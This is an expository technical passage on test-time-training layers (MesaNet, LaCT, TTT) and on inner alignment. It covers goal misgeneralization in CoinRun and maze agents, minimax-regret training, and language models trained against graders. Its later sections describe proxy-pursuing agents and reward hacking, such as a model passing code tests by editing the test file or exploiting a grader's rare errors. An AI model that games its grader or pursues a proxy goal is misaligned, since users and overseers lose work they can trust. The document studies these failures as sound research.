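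The choice of inner loss also affects outer training. In *ViT³*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers that differed only in their inner loss. Accuracy was 79.2% with squared error, 78.9% with the dot product and 76.5% with absolute error. The gradient of the absolute error depends only on the sign of each error, so a small change in a value usually leaves the update unchanged. Outer training therefore has almost no signal for adjusting $\theta_V$.

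### MesaNet: solving the inner problem almost exactly

The sequence-prediction experiments described earlier included a network with a built-in least-squares layer, called a mesa layer. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MESANET*, made this layer fast enough for language models with a billion parameters. At every token it minimizes

$$\mathcal L_t(\Phi)=\tfrac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\zeta_{tt'}\,\|v_{t'}-\Phi k_{t'}\|^2+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top),$$

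where the factors $\zeta_{tt'}$ let the layer forget older tokens and $\Lambda$ is a ridge penalty. Applied to the query, the minimizer gives

$$G_t\,(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t,\qquad G_t=\sum_{t'}\zeta_{tt'}v_{t'}k_{t'}^\top,\qquad H_t=\sum_{t'}\zeta_{tt'}k_{t'}k_{t'}^\top.$$

The layer needs to store only the two matrices, not the tokens. It computes $(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t$ with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver for linear equations, running 30 steps in both training and inference. With no steps, the output is $G_tq_t$, which is linear attention with forgetting.

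The main test compared the perplexity of billion-parameter models on held-out text after training on 50 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so lower is better. MesaNet reached 10.83, compared with 11.01 for DeltaNet, which takes one squared-error gradient step per token, and 10.89 for Gated DeltaNet, which adds forgetting. Solving the inner problem almost exactly therefore improved perplexity by only about half a percent over the best one-step model. Forgetting appears to matter more. The original mesa layer also solved its least-squares problem exactly but could not train with forgetting, and its perplexity at 400 million parameters was about 3.2 points worse.

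MesaNet matched a transformer's average perplexity across six collections of text, though the recurrent models, including MesaNet, did better early in a sequence and the transformer later. On tasks that require recalling details from the context, MesaNet scored 41.8%, the highest of the recurrent models but below the transformer's 52.3%.

von Oswald and colleagues also ran the trained model with fewer solver steps. When they cut the number equally everywhere, the outer loss rose. When each solve instead stopped at a set error tolerance, the model needed only about nine steps on average and did as well as with 30. In MesaNet, then, lowering the inner objective also lowers the outer loss, until the solver is close enough to the minimum that further steps make no difference.

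### Evidence against the memory interpretation

Liu and colleagues found that extra inner steps in trained models lower the inner loss but worsen performance. They studied two designs with dot-product losses. One, LaCT, updates its fast weights on large chunks of text. They tested it in a 760-million-parameter language model and in a model that renders a scene from new viewpoints. The other, ViTTT, is Han and colleagues' image classifier.

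One experiment reversed the sign of the inner updates, so that each step raised the inner loss, and retrained the models from scratch. Another experiment used the key in place of the query.

| Version | Language perplexity (lower is better) | Rendering quality in decibels | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

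Liu and colleagues also plotted the keys and queries of a LaCT model and found that they occupied clearly different regions, so the fast network receives queries unlike the keys it has just learned from. They conclude that these layers do not work by storing and retrieving key-value pairs.

The result about queries has some independent support. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) simplified a similar layer so that it outputs its prediction for the key, using the weights from before the update. Their language model's loss rose from 2.818 to 2.819, which they consider within the noise. They suggest that nearby attention layers already supply enough local context, so the lack of effect may be due as much to the surrounding network as to the memory.

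### From gradient steps to linear attention

Liu and colleagues' alternative explanation starts from the chain rule. Write the fast network as $f(x)=W\phi(x)$, where $W$ is its last layer and $\phi$ is everything before it. For any inner loss, the gradient with respect to $W$ is the derivative with respect to the output, multiplied by $\phi(k)^\top$. After one step per token,

$$W_t=W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{t}g_i\,\phi_{i-1}(k_i)^\top,\qquad g_i=-\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f(k_i)},$$

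where $\phi_i$ is $\phi$ with its weights as they stand after token $i$. Applying the updated network to the query gives

$$W_t\,\phi_t(q_t)=W_0\,\phi_t(q_t)+\sum_{i=1}^{t}g_i\,\big[\phi_{i-1}(k_i)^\top\phi_t(q_t)\big].$$

This has the form of linear attention. Each token contributes a vector $g_i$, weighted by how well its transformed key matches the transformed query. With the dot-product loss, $g_i$ is $\eta v_i$. Momentum in the inner updates only rescales these vectors. The derivation requires the last layer of the fast network to be linear and have no bias term.

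Much of the layers' complexity also appeared unnecessary. When Liu and colleagues updated only the last layer of LaCT's fast network, perplexity improved from 16.43 to 15.93. Reducing LaCT all the way to plain linear attention raised perplexity only to 16.80, and the corresponding reduction raised ViTTT's accuracy slightly, to 79.54%.

The identity is consistent with the layers having a memory and learning. The earlier work on sequence prediction used the same identity in the opposite direction, to show that linear attention can carry out a gradient step. Plain linear attention is a simple memory. If the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, the matrix $\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$ returns exactly $v_i$ when the query is $k_i$. With squared error, $g_i=\eta(v_i-f(k_i))$ depends on what the memory already contains, so the layer can replace $a$ with $b$. The label "linear attention" covers both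 a memory that corrects its stored values and one that only adds to them.

### How the projections absorb the sign

The derivation does explain why gradient ascent works with the dot-product loss. Let $s$ be $+1$ for descent and $-1$ for ascent. For a linear fast network,

$$W_t=W_0+s\,\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\theta_Vx_i)\,k_i^\top.$$

Only the product $s\,\theta_V$ matters, so ascent with the projection $-\theta_V$ gives the same result as descent with $\theta_V$. Suppose the memory starts empty, $\eta$ is ½, and a single token has key 1 and value 3. Descent stores 1.5, and a query of 2 returns 3. A network trained with ascent can learn the value $-3$ instead, and it also stores 1.5 and returns 3. The inner loss falls from 0 to −4.5 with descent and rises from 0 to 4.5 with ascent.

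Hu proves a similar equivalence without changing the values, by negating the initial weights of the fast network's last layer and the weights applied to the network's output. This also works for nonlinear fast networks. Training need not find exact mirror images, so small differences like those in the table can occur. One of the comparisons was also incomplete, because the ascent option in the ViTTT code that Hu inspected reverses the updates in only one of the layer's two branches.

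The outer loss therefore determines what the projections, the inner update and the readout compute together, but not the inner objective. The descent network and its mirror image give the same output for every possible input, so the difference between their inner objectives cannot raise the outer loss under any distribution shift. In the maze example, by contrast, the two goals would lead to different behavior if the maze contained a blue door.

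This freedom remains even with an exact solver. In MesaNet, doubling every value and halving the weights that read the layer's output leaves all predictions unchanged but quadruples the inner loss. So if one trained model has a lower inner loss than another, that alone is not evidence that its memory is better.

### Where the direction does matter

The argument about signs fails for squared error. Ascent with negated values gives the update

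$$W\leftarrow W+\eta\,(v+Wk)k^\top,$$

which adds the old prediction where descent subtracts it. If the same pair, with a key of length 1, occurs five times and $\eta$ is ½, descent brings the stored value to 0.97 of its target. Ascent brings it to 6.6 times the target, and the error keeps growing.

Hu trained small squared-error classifiers from scratch on an eight-class task, some with descent and some with ascent. Descent reached 79.5% accuracy and ascent 70.4%. The ascent version was still far more accurate than guessing, but the surrounding network could not fully compensate for the reversed direction. The experiment was small, with three random seeds, and we can't infer from it how large the difference would be in a language model.

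Hu also changed the inner updates of trained TTT-Linear language models without retraining the models. TTT-Linear uses a squared-error loss on a normalized prediction. On the text of *War and Peace*, reversing the updates raised the perplexity of the 760-million-parameter model from 12.8 to 2,596, and turning them off raised it to 54.2. These models therefore depend heavily on their inner updates. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who retrained their models.

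In another test, Hu removed only the part of the gradient that subtracts the memory's current prediction, and perplexity rose by just 3%, to 13.2. We can't infer from this how much of the benefit comes from correcting old information, because the rest of the gradient still depends on the memory's contents through the normalization, and perplexity on a novel doesn't directly measure how well the memory revises conflicting facts.

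The normalization also helps explain why the effect was small. If every normalized prediction $\hat z$ has the same length, then

$$\tfrac12\|\hat z-v\|^2=\text{constant}-\langle\hat z,v\rangle$$

for any fixed value $v$, so the squared error behaves like a dot-product loss. TTT-Linear starts training in almost exactly this condition. Training then learns a different scale for each coordinate, which brings back some dependence on the prediction. Even when the designers have written the inner objective down, we need to examine its gradient in the trained model to know what the layer does.

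### Using next-token prediction as the inner objective

Predicting values from keys has no fixed connection to predicting text. Tandon and colleagues replaced it with the outer loss itself. While their model reads a text, it takes gradient steps on its own next-token loss,

$$\ell_t(W)=-\log p_W(x_t\mid\text{earlier tokens}),$$

and uses the updated weights to predict later tokens. The updates occur in chunks of 1,000 tokens and change only some of the weights in the last quarter of the network. Outer training minimizes the loss of these predictions and takes the updates into account.

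The comparison used models with 760 million parameters and contexts of about 8,000 tokens. A baseline without inner updates had a loss of 2.827. Inner updates trained on key–value prediction lowered the loss to 2.818, and those trained on next-token prediction lowered it to 2.806. The final version, which updates fewer but larger parts of the network, reached 2.805. The total improvement lowers perplexity by about 2%, and more than half of it came with the switch from key–value to next-token prediction. That switch also replaced separate losses in each layer with a single loss at the end of the network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of matching the outer loss.

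Even here, the two objectives match only in form, because the inner loss covers tokens the model has already seen and the outer loss covers the next one. An update that improves predictions of past tokens can make predictions of future tokens worse. Outer training reduces this risk by choosing starting weights from which updates tend to help. In a small test without attention, Tandon and colleagues trained one model to account for the updates and another as if no updates would follow. Both then used the same inner loss and update rule. The first did almost as well as a model with full attention, but the second did only slightly better than a model with no memory.

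With 3 billion parameters, the method kept pace with full attention in average loss up to 128,000 tokens, while other recurrent models fell behind. But it found a passkey hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Such lookups are rare and have little effect on average next-token loss, so an inner objective can match that loss without preserving the details they require.

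Two methods from 2026 train individual layers on approximations to next-token prediction that take less compute. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds each value from the embeddings of nearby tokens, including later ones. Its theorem considers a token A that is followed by B and later appears again. When A reappears, the model becomes more likely to predict B if the layer stored B's embedding as the value, but more likely to predict A if it stored A's own. The proof assumes that embeddings of different tokens are nearly perpendicular and that unrelated tokens cancel out on average. It also fixes the reconstruction target in advance, whereas earlier layers in a real network could bind neighbouring tokens and so give a key–value layer the right pairs.

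Qwen3-4B, an open language model, was given the same additional training with and without the method, then tested on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and tracking in long texts. At 64,000 tokens, it scored 78.7% with the method and 74.3% without it. At 4,000 tokens, it scored slightly lower with the method, at 96.1% compared with 96.6% without it.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) uses the same layer's hidden state at the next position as the target. On Qwen3-4B with 16,000 tokens, this target scored 82.4% on RULER, while targets that blended several neighbouring positions scored 69% to 73%, even when all of those positions came later. The training and update rule were otherwise the same, so the exact choice of target made a large difference here.

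### When more inner steps help and when they hurt

MesaNet's results may differ from Liu and colleagues' because outer training fits the rest of the network to a particular solver's output. Changing the solver after training gives the later layers inputs they did not train on. MesaNet trains with the nearly exact solver it will use, whereas the LaCT models received their extra steps only after training. Liu and colleagues attribute the harm from extra steps to such a mismatch.

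The regression example in the first section has the same pattern. Its model learned the best step size for one inner step, so adding a second step lowered the inner objective but raised the outer loss. When trained with two steps instead, the model learns a step size of about 0.073, again goes halfway to the least-squares slope, and has the same error of 0.5. This model clearly learns from its examples, so the finding about extra steps is not evidence against learning in the inner loop.

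| System | Solver in training | Solver in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT | The standard number of steps | More steps | Worse |
| Han and colleagues' classifiers | 1, 2 or 3 passes over the input | The same | 78.9%, 79.1%, 79.2% |
| MesaNet | 30 steps | Fewer steps everywhere | Worse |
| MesaNet | 30 steps | About 9 on average, with a fixed tolerance | The same |
| Ouyang and colleagues' method | Small dot-product updates | One ridge regression | Better than the released model |

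The classifiers that Han and colleagues trained with extra passes support the explanation, although training with four passes became unstable and accuracy never exceeded 57%. The last row shows that changing the solver after training isn't always harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, Ouyang and colleagues raised the average RULER score from 55.8% to 59.7% by solving a ridge regression over the prompt, although training had used only dot-product updates. Applying a dot-product update once to the whole prompt reduced the score to 12.6%. That update lacks the inverse matrix that corrects for unequal variation in the keys, so the most common directions dominate it. Ouyang and colleagues did not report the trained model's score with its original small updates, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the better solver.

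*FocuSFT* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) changed the procedure even more, taking two inner steps on each training example and none when the model was in use. The model still scored about 10 to 14 percentage points higher than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning on a test of reasoning over long texts. The inner steps served only to improve the gradients for outer training, so the final model did not depend on them.

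What matters, then, is how much the change of solver alters the layer's output and whether the rest of the network can use the new output. Stopping MesaNet's solver at a small tolerance hardly changes the output because the solver is already near the minimum. A linear layer with a dot-product loss has no minimum to approach. Repeating its update on the same context $K$ times makes the context's contribution $K$ times as large, and the later layers did not train on outputs of that size. (LaCT's normalization of its weights limits this growth, but does not make the loss lowest where the predictions equal the values.)

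A solver error that is harmless in short texts can also raise the loss in longer ones. In most MesaNet layers, one or two of the parallel units need more solver steps as the text gets longer, because their equations become harder to solve. A small fixed number of steps therefore raises the loss most on later tokens, even if it is enough for early ones. With a fixed error tolerance, the solver takes more steps when the equations are harder, and von Oswald and colleagues found that loosening the tolerance raised the loss about equally at all positions.

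## Agents that learn a goal which only coincides with the reward

Reinforcement learning can produce an agent that earns nearly all the available reward in training by pursuing a proxy, something that only coincides with the reward there. When the proxy no longer coincides with the reward, the agent may still competently pursue the proxy instead of the intended goal. In simple video games, adding some training levels where the proxy and the goal differ usually prevents this. Training for average reward can neglect these levels if they are rare. In theory, training for worst-case performance avoids this problem.

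### Rewards that exist only in training

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of an environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the weights of the policy to raise its expected return,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

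where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma<1$ makes later rewards count for less. The outer loss is the negative of $V$. The reward drives the weight updates, but the policy usually doesn't receive it as an input. After training, the agent acts on its observations alone.

The alignment researcher Jan Leike builds a formal definition on this fact in *What is inner alignment?*. He starts from agents that learn how to learn by training on many tasks. Such an agent attempts each task several times and keeps its memory between attempts, so it can learn a new task in context. Normally it sees rewards while it does this, but in Leike's setup it gets only observations. The training algorithm adds up the rewards after each task and uses them to update the weights. To do well on a new task, the policy has to infer from its observations what is rewarded. Leike defines a policy as inner misaligned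 if its implicit reward function does not match the desired one on the tasks it faces in deployment.

His toy example is a multi-armed bandit, a set of slot machines (the "arms") from which the agent chooses repeatedly. Each pull returns a vector $o$ instead of a payoff. The reward $r=f(o)$ is hidden, but $f$ is the same for every bandit, so the agent needs an approximate copy $\hat f$. If the vectors later come from a different distribution, $\hat f$ may be badly wrong on them.

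For a simple example, take the parabola from the regression section, $f(o)=o^2$, and two arms that each always return their own fixed number $o$. The agent tries both arms and then keeps pulling the one it rates higher. In training, the numbers are drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, and the agent's copy of $f$ is the best-fitting line on that range, $\hat f(o)=o-\tfrac16$.

| Observations | Squared error of $\hat f$ | Reward per pull after trying both | Best possible | Random choice |
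|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[0,1]$ (training) | 0.006 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| $[1,2]$ | 1.34 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.33 |
| $[-1,0]$ | 1.34 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The copy is equally inaccurate on both new ranges. On $[1,2]$ this costs nothing, because the agent only has to rank the arms, and a larger number still means a larger reward. On $[-1,0]$ the ranking is reversed, so the agent always settles on the worse arm and earns half as much as it would by choosing at random. A predictor pays for every error in $\hat f$, but an agent pays only for errors that change its choice. (Training here gives every increasing $\hat f$ the same score, so it would not even favour the best line.)

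Leike proposes retraining the agent on the new distribution, which requires a reward function we can trust there. We also need to notice that the distribution has changed, possibly because of the agent's own actions, and keep the agent out of dangerous situations until the retraining has worked.

### Pseudo-alignment and the two gaps

Hubinger and colleagues call an agent pseudo-aligned if its inner objective agrees with the outer one on the training data but not on all the data it might see later. They describe three forms of pseudo-alignment, which the objective gap and solver gap help distinguish.

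In proxy alignment, the agent pursues something causally linked to the reward. For example, a hypothetical cleaning robot that maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will keep floors clean until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another that maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. The objective gap can stay close to zero throughout training, then widen when a new option appears.

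In approximate alignment, the network cannot represent the reward function exactly, just as a straight line cannot match a parabola exactly. The objective gap may be positive from the start, and a shift in the inputs can enlarge it.

In suboptimality alignment, a negative solver gap offsets a positive objective gap, as with the earlier robot that believes it destroys dirt. Hubinger and colleagues also imagine an agent with a simple strategy that suits the outer objective and a complicated one that does not. Suppose the simple strategy earns a reward of 1, the maximum, and scores 5 on the inner objective, while the complicated one earns 0 and scores 8. While the agent knows only the simple strategy, the objective gap is 1, the solver gap is −1 and the agent earns full reward. When it discovers and adopts the complicated strategy, the solver gap rises to zero and the agent loses all its reward.

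Training can fail to rule out a proxy goal even when the data show which goal is right. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that the reward depends on the lamp. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that maximizes button presses behaves the same way as one that maximizes light, so both earn the same reward.

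A proxy can also save computation. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who wants to avoid pain doesn't need to make that inference. If an agent can use the saved computation to make better plans, it may earn more reward with an imperfect proxy than with the right goal.

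### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to optimize something else. Their best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. In the test levels, they placed the coin at a random reachable location. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

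The researchers then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and higher percentages reduced them further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the failure with a different training algorithm. When they instead spread the training coins over the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

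Slightly varying the training environment does not always prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped more as the region grew. But the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner had already become an unreliable guide to where the cheese was.

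This failure can also occur when the reward's location is unpredictable. In a second maze task, the agent learned to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Leike describes an earlier version in which the agent trained on a yellow gem and later consistently chose a yellow star over a red gem. He concedes that it is in a way unreasonable to expect the agent to know which feature matters. Colour and shape predicted the reward equally well in training, so the choice is an error only if the designers intended the agent to follow shape, which the training data did not show.

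*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the preference for colour but found that changing only the random seed of training could switch an agent's preference to shape. It traced the effect to which of the image's three colour channels the agent used to detect its target.

In a third task, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys it already owned, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

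### Two proxies in one agent

Each CoinRun agent has an "actor" output that chooses actions and a "critic" output that estimates future reward and helps train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to them. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

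The actor's behaviour thus fits the goal "move right", and the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall", but neither fits "get the coin". Someone who treated the critic's estimates as the agent's inner objective would have predicted that the agent stops at the wall. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. An agent can run right by habit, without searching through plans or representing a goal, and still fail in this way.

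Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone. In the new setting, the agent must be capable of the intended task but behave consistently with some other goal. They count an agent as capable if brief tuning would make it do the task well. One of their examples is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and did far worse than a random policy. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to detect the mistake.

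A language model showed a similar pattern without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten example dialogues in which the model's replies were questions about the values of two unknowns, followed by the value of an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher responded with a question about the value of 6. The examples fitted both "ask for what is missing" and "ask something first", much as the maze examples fitted both colour and shape.

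### Levels that separate the goal from the proxy

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain mathematically why rare counterexamples may fail to correct an agent. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the true goal. The regret is the shortfall from the best policy for that level:

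$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy has regret above $C$ on the true goal. For a mouse that should find cheese but might head for a corner instead, a maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, while most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

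Suppose that all returns lie between 0 and 1, and that a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, while the rest are non-distinguishing. If a policy pursues the proxy everywhere and has regret above $C$ in each distinguishing level, its average regret is at most $\alpha$ in training and more than $\beta C$ in deployment.

Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so assume it may return any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, the proxy policy qualifies. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.02$, $C=\tfrac12$ and $\beta=1$, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in use. Because it loses more than $\alpha C$ in training, it would no longer qualify once $\alpha$ reached 0.04. The theorem shows only that an agent could learn the proxy policy. Which acceptable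 policy it learns depends on the network and the training algorithm.

Minimax regret replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_\theta\;G(\pi;\theta).$$

In the theorem, the policy observes the level, so a single policy could act optimally in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore under every distribution of levels. The proxy policy does not meet this bound, however rare the distinguishing levels are, because its worst-case regret exceeds 0.5. Applying the result does not require knowing the proxy or the levels the agent will face in use, but a worst-case regret of $\varepsilon$ is much harder to achieve than an average regret of $\varepsilon$.

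Maximizing the lowest return would work less well than minimizing the highest regret. If one maze is unsolvable, every policy has the same lowest return, which gives no basis for choosing among them. Every policy has zero regret in that maze, so the maze does not affect the highest regret.

### Minimax regret in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid-world tasks. In two, a mouse looks for cheese, and the proxy is a corner in one and a dish in the other. The third task uses keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

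Standard training, which samples levels at a fixed rate, needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner and keys-and-chests tasks, but only 1% in the dish task. The 2% that greatly reduced failures in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

The regret-based methods add an "adversary", a procedure that estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps the highest-regret levels for further training. PLR$^\perp$ can only reuse levels it has already sampled, while ACCEL also edits levels to make similar ones. In the corner task, both methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. When regret was calculated exactly, ACCEL worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

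Regret can rarely be calculated exactly, so the practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level minus its current return. If an agent has never opened more than one of a level's three chests and still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more. This kind of error is likely in keys and chests, where chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels and an agent seldom opens many by luck. With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse there than standard training.

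The adversary also cannot train the agent on levels it never finds. When no training level was distinguishing, ACCEL prevented the failure only if its edits could create distinguishing levels. Importance weighting has the same limitation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, which a designer is most likely to have overlooked.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) address the weak point of these methods in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They propose an estimate of regret that identifies difficult levels better than existing ones, and a way of generating levels that works better in large environments. They aim to improve generalization overall, so their methods may or may not help with misgeneralized goals.

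### Predicting the learned goal from the training history

The minimax theorem limits the damage from any proxy but doesn't predict which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026) try to make that prediction in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents in mazes to reach an object with a given colour and shape. Some agents had one goal and others had two in succession. The researchers then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

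The agents chose fairly consistently, although they had never been trained to choose between such objects. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the rest about 90% of the time. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found. Goals from the first stage still influenced agents after the second.

Brown and Young explain this with a small model. Each feature has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of the weights of its features. Training on a goal with features $\phi$ (1 for each feature present, 0 otherwise) raises the goal's value to a fixed level $v$. If all features are equally easy to learn, the update is

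$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{v-\phi\cdot w}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi.$$

With $v=1$ and weights starting at zero, training first on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a weight of ½ each. When training switches to a red ring, the ring already has a value of ½ because it is red, so the missing ½ is split equally between "red" and "ring". The final weights are ¾ for red, ½ for cross and ¼ for ring. In this simplified model, the agent values the red cross at 1.25 and the red ring at 1, so it prefers its old goal to the one it has just trained on. The ring shape gets only half the weight it would have had without the earlier stage, because "red" already accounted for part of the reward.

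The full model also fits how easily agents learn each feature and how often they confuse one feature with another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for little of the overall variation. Brown and Young used one type of network, simple mazes and one random seed per agent. Using a single seed matters because changing the seed was enough to reverse the colour preference in the 2023 study. Brown and Young argue, though, that their many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds.

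### Can behaviour show which goal an agent has?

All these experiments infer goals from behaviour, and there is a strong argument that behaviour cannot reveal them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns rewards into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The CoinRun agent could want to reach the end and plan well, want the coin and plan badly, or even want to avoid the end and always choose the worst action for doing so.

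Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior does not identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations are degenerate, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible one. They wrote about human preferences, but the argument applies to any policy. To infer the goal, we need an assumption about how well the agent plans, and we cannot get that assumption from observing its behavior.

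Even when an agent is competent, its behaviour in training doesn't always determine what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent maximizes a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training. In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and then a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure. Given the data from before the change, the benefit the system expects from one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so an observer can't tell which it will choose. In other cases, the data do rule out some actions.

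*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that probing a network's internals for goals is difficult because it requires a list of goals specific enough to probe for. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural evidence with evidence from the network's internals. It decodes an agent's plans and its representation of the environment during a navigation task, so that researchers can judge the agent's actions against both that representation and the true state of the environment.

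The usual reply to the objection is that an agent that skillfully follows a bad guide loses reward whether or not it represents "follow the guide" anywhere. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only the behaviour, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the loss without attributing any goal to the trained agent. This reply is sufficient for measuring the damage in a given environment.

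To predict what a change to the agent would do, we need to know which goal it has learned. If the CoinRun agent seeks the coin but searches for it badly, its failure is a solver gap, and better planning should bring it to the coin. If it seeks the right-hand end, its failure is an objective gap, and better planning will only get it past the coin more reliably. Both explanations can fit the current agent's behavior in every level, so testing it in more levels may not show which is right. Improving its planner would, but by then a wrong guess could be harmful.

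## Language models trained to satisfy a grader

The video game agents in the last section had a correct reward but learned a goal that diverged from it. With language models, the reward itself can be wrong. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train models against a grader, whose score stands in for what users want. The model may find responses that the grader overrates. It may also learn to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. That goal matches the reward in training but can fail when nobody is grading or when the model is wrong about what the grader rewards.

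### Training against a grader

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that can already answer requests. The model writes several responses to each prompt $x$, a grader scores them, and training makes the above-average responses more likely. For code, the grader may be a test suite. For other tasks, it may be another language model that checks the response against written criteria, or a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgments.

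To train a reward model $\hat r$, people compare pairs of responses. If they prefer $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-[\hat r(x,a)-\hat r(x,b)]}\big).$$

This is the logistic loss from the classification section, with the difference in scores as the margin. The reward model is trained on this surrogate loss, and the policy then maximizes the model's score $\hat r$, which is itself a surrogate for the true value $r$.

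If the grader's reward $\hat r$ equals the intended reward $r$ for every response the model might give, "do what the grader rewards" and "do what the user wants" lead to the same behaviour. For example, if a test suite catches every bug, the code that passes is the code the user asked for, and training gives both rules the same score. The two rules diverge only where the grader is wrong, such as when a program can pass by editing the test file.

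### Optimization seeks out the errors

A grader that is almost always right can still produce a useless policy. Let a learned reward give 1 to an action that is really worth 0 and that makes up 0.1% of the training data. On every other action it is exact, and the best of them is worth 0.9. The average error is

$$0.001\times|1-0|=0.001.$$

The policy that maximizes the learned reward always takes the overrated action. It earns 0 instead of 0.9.

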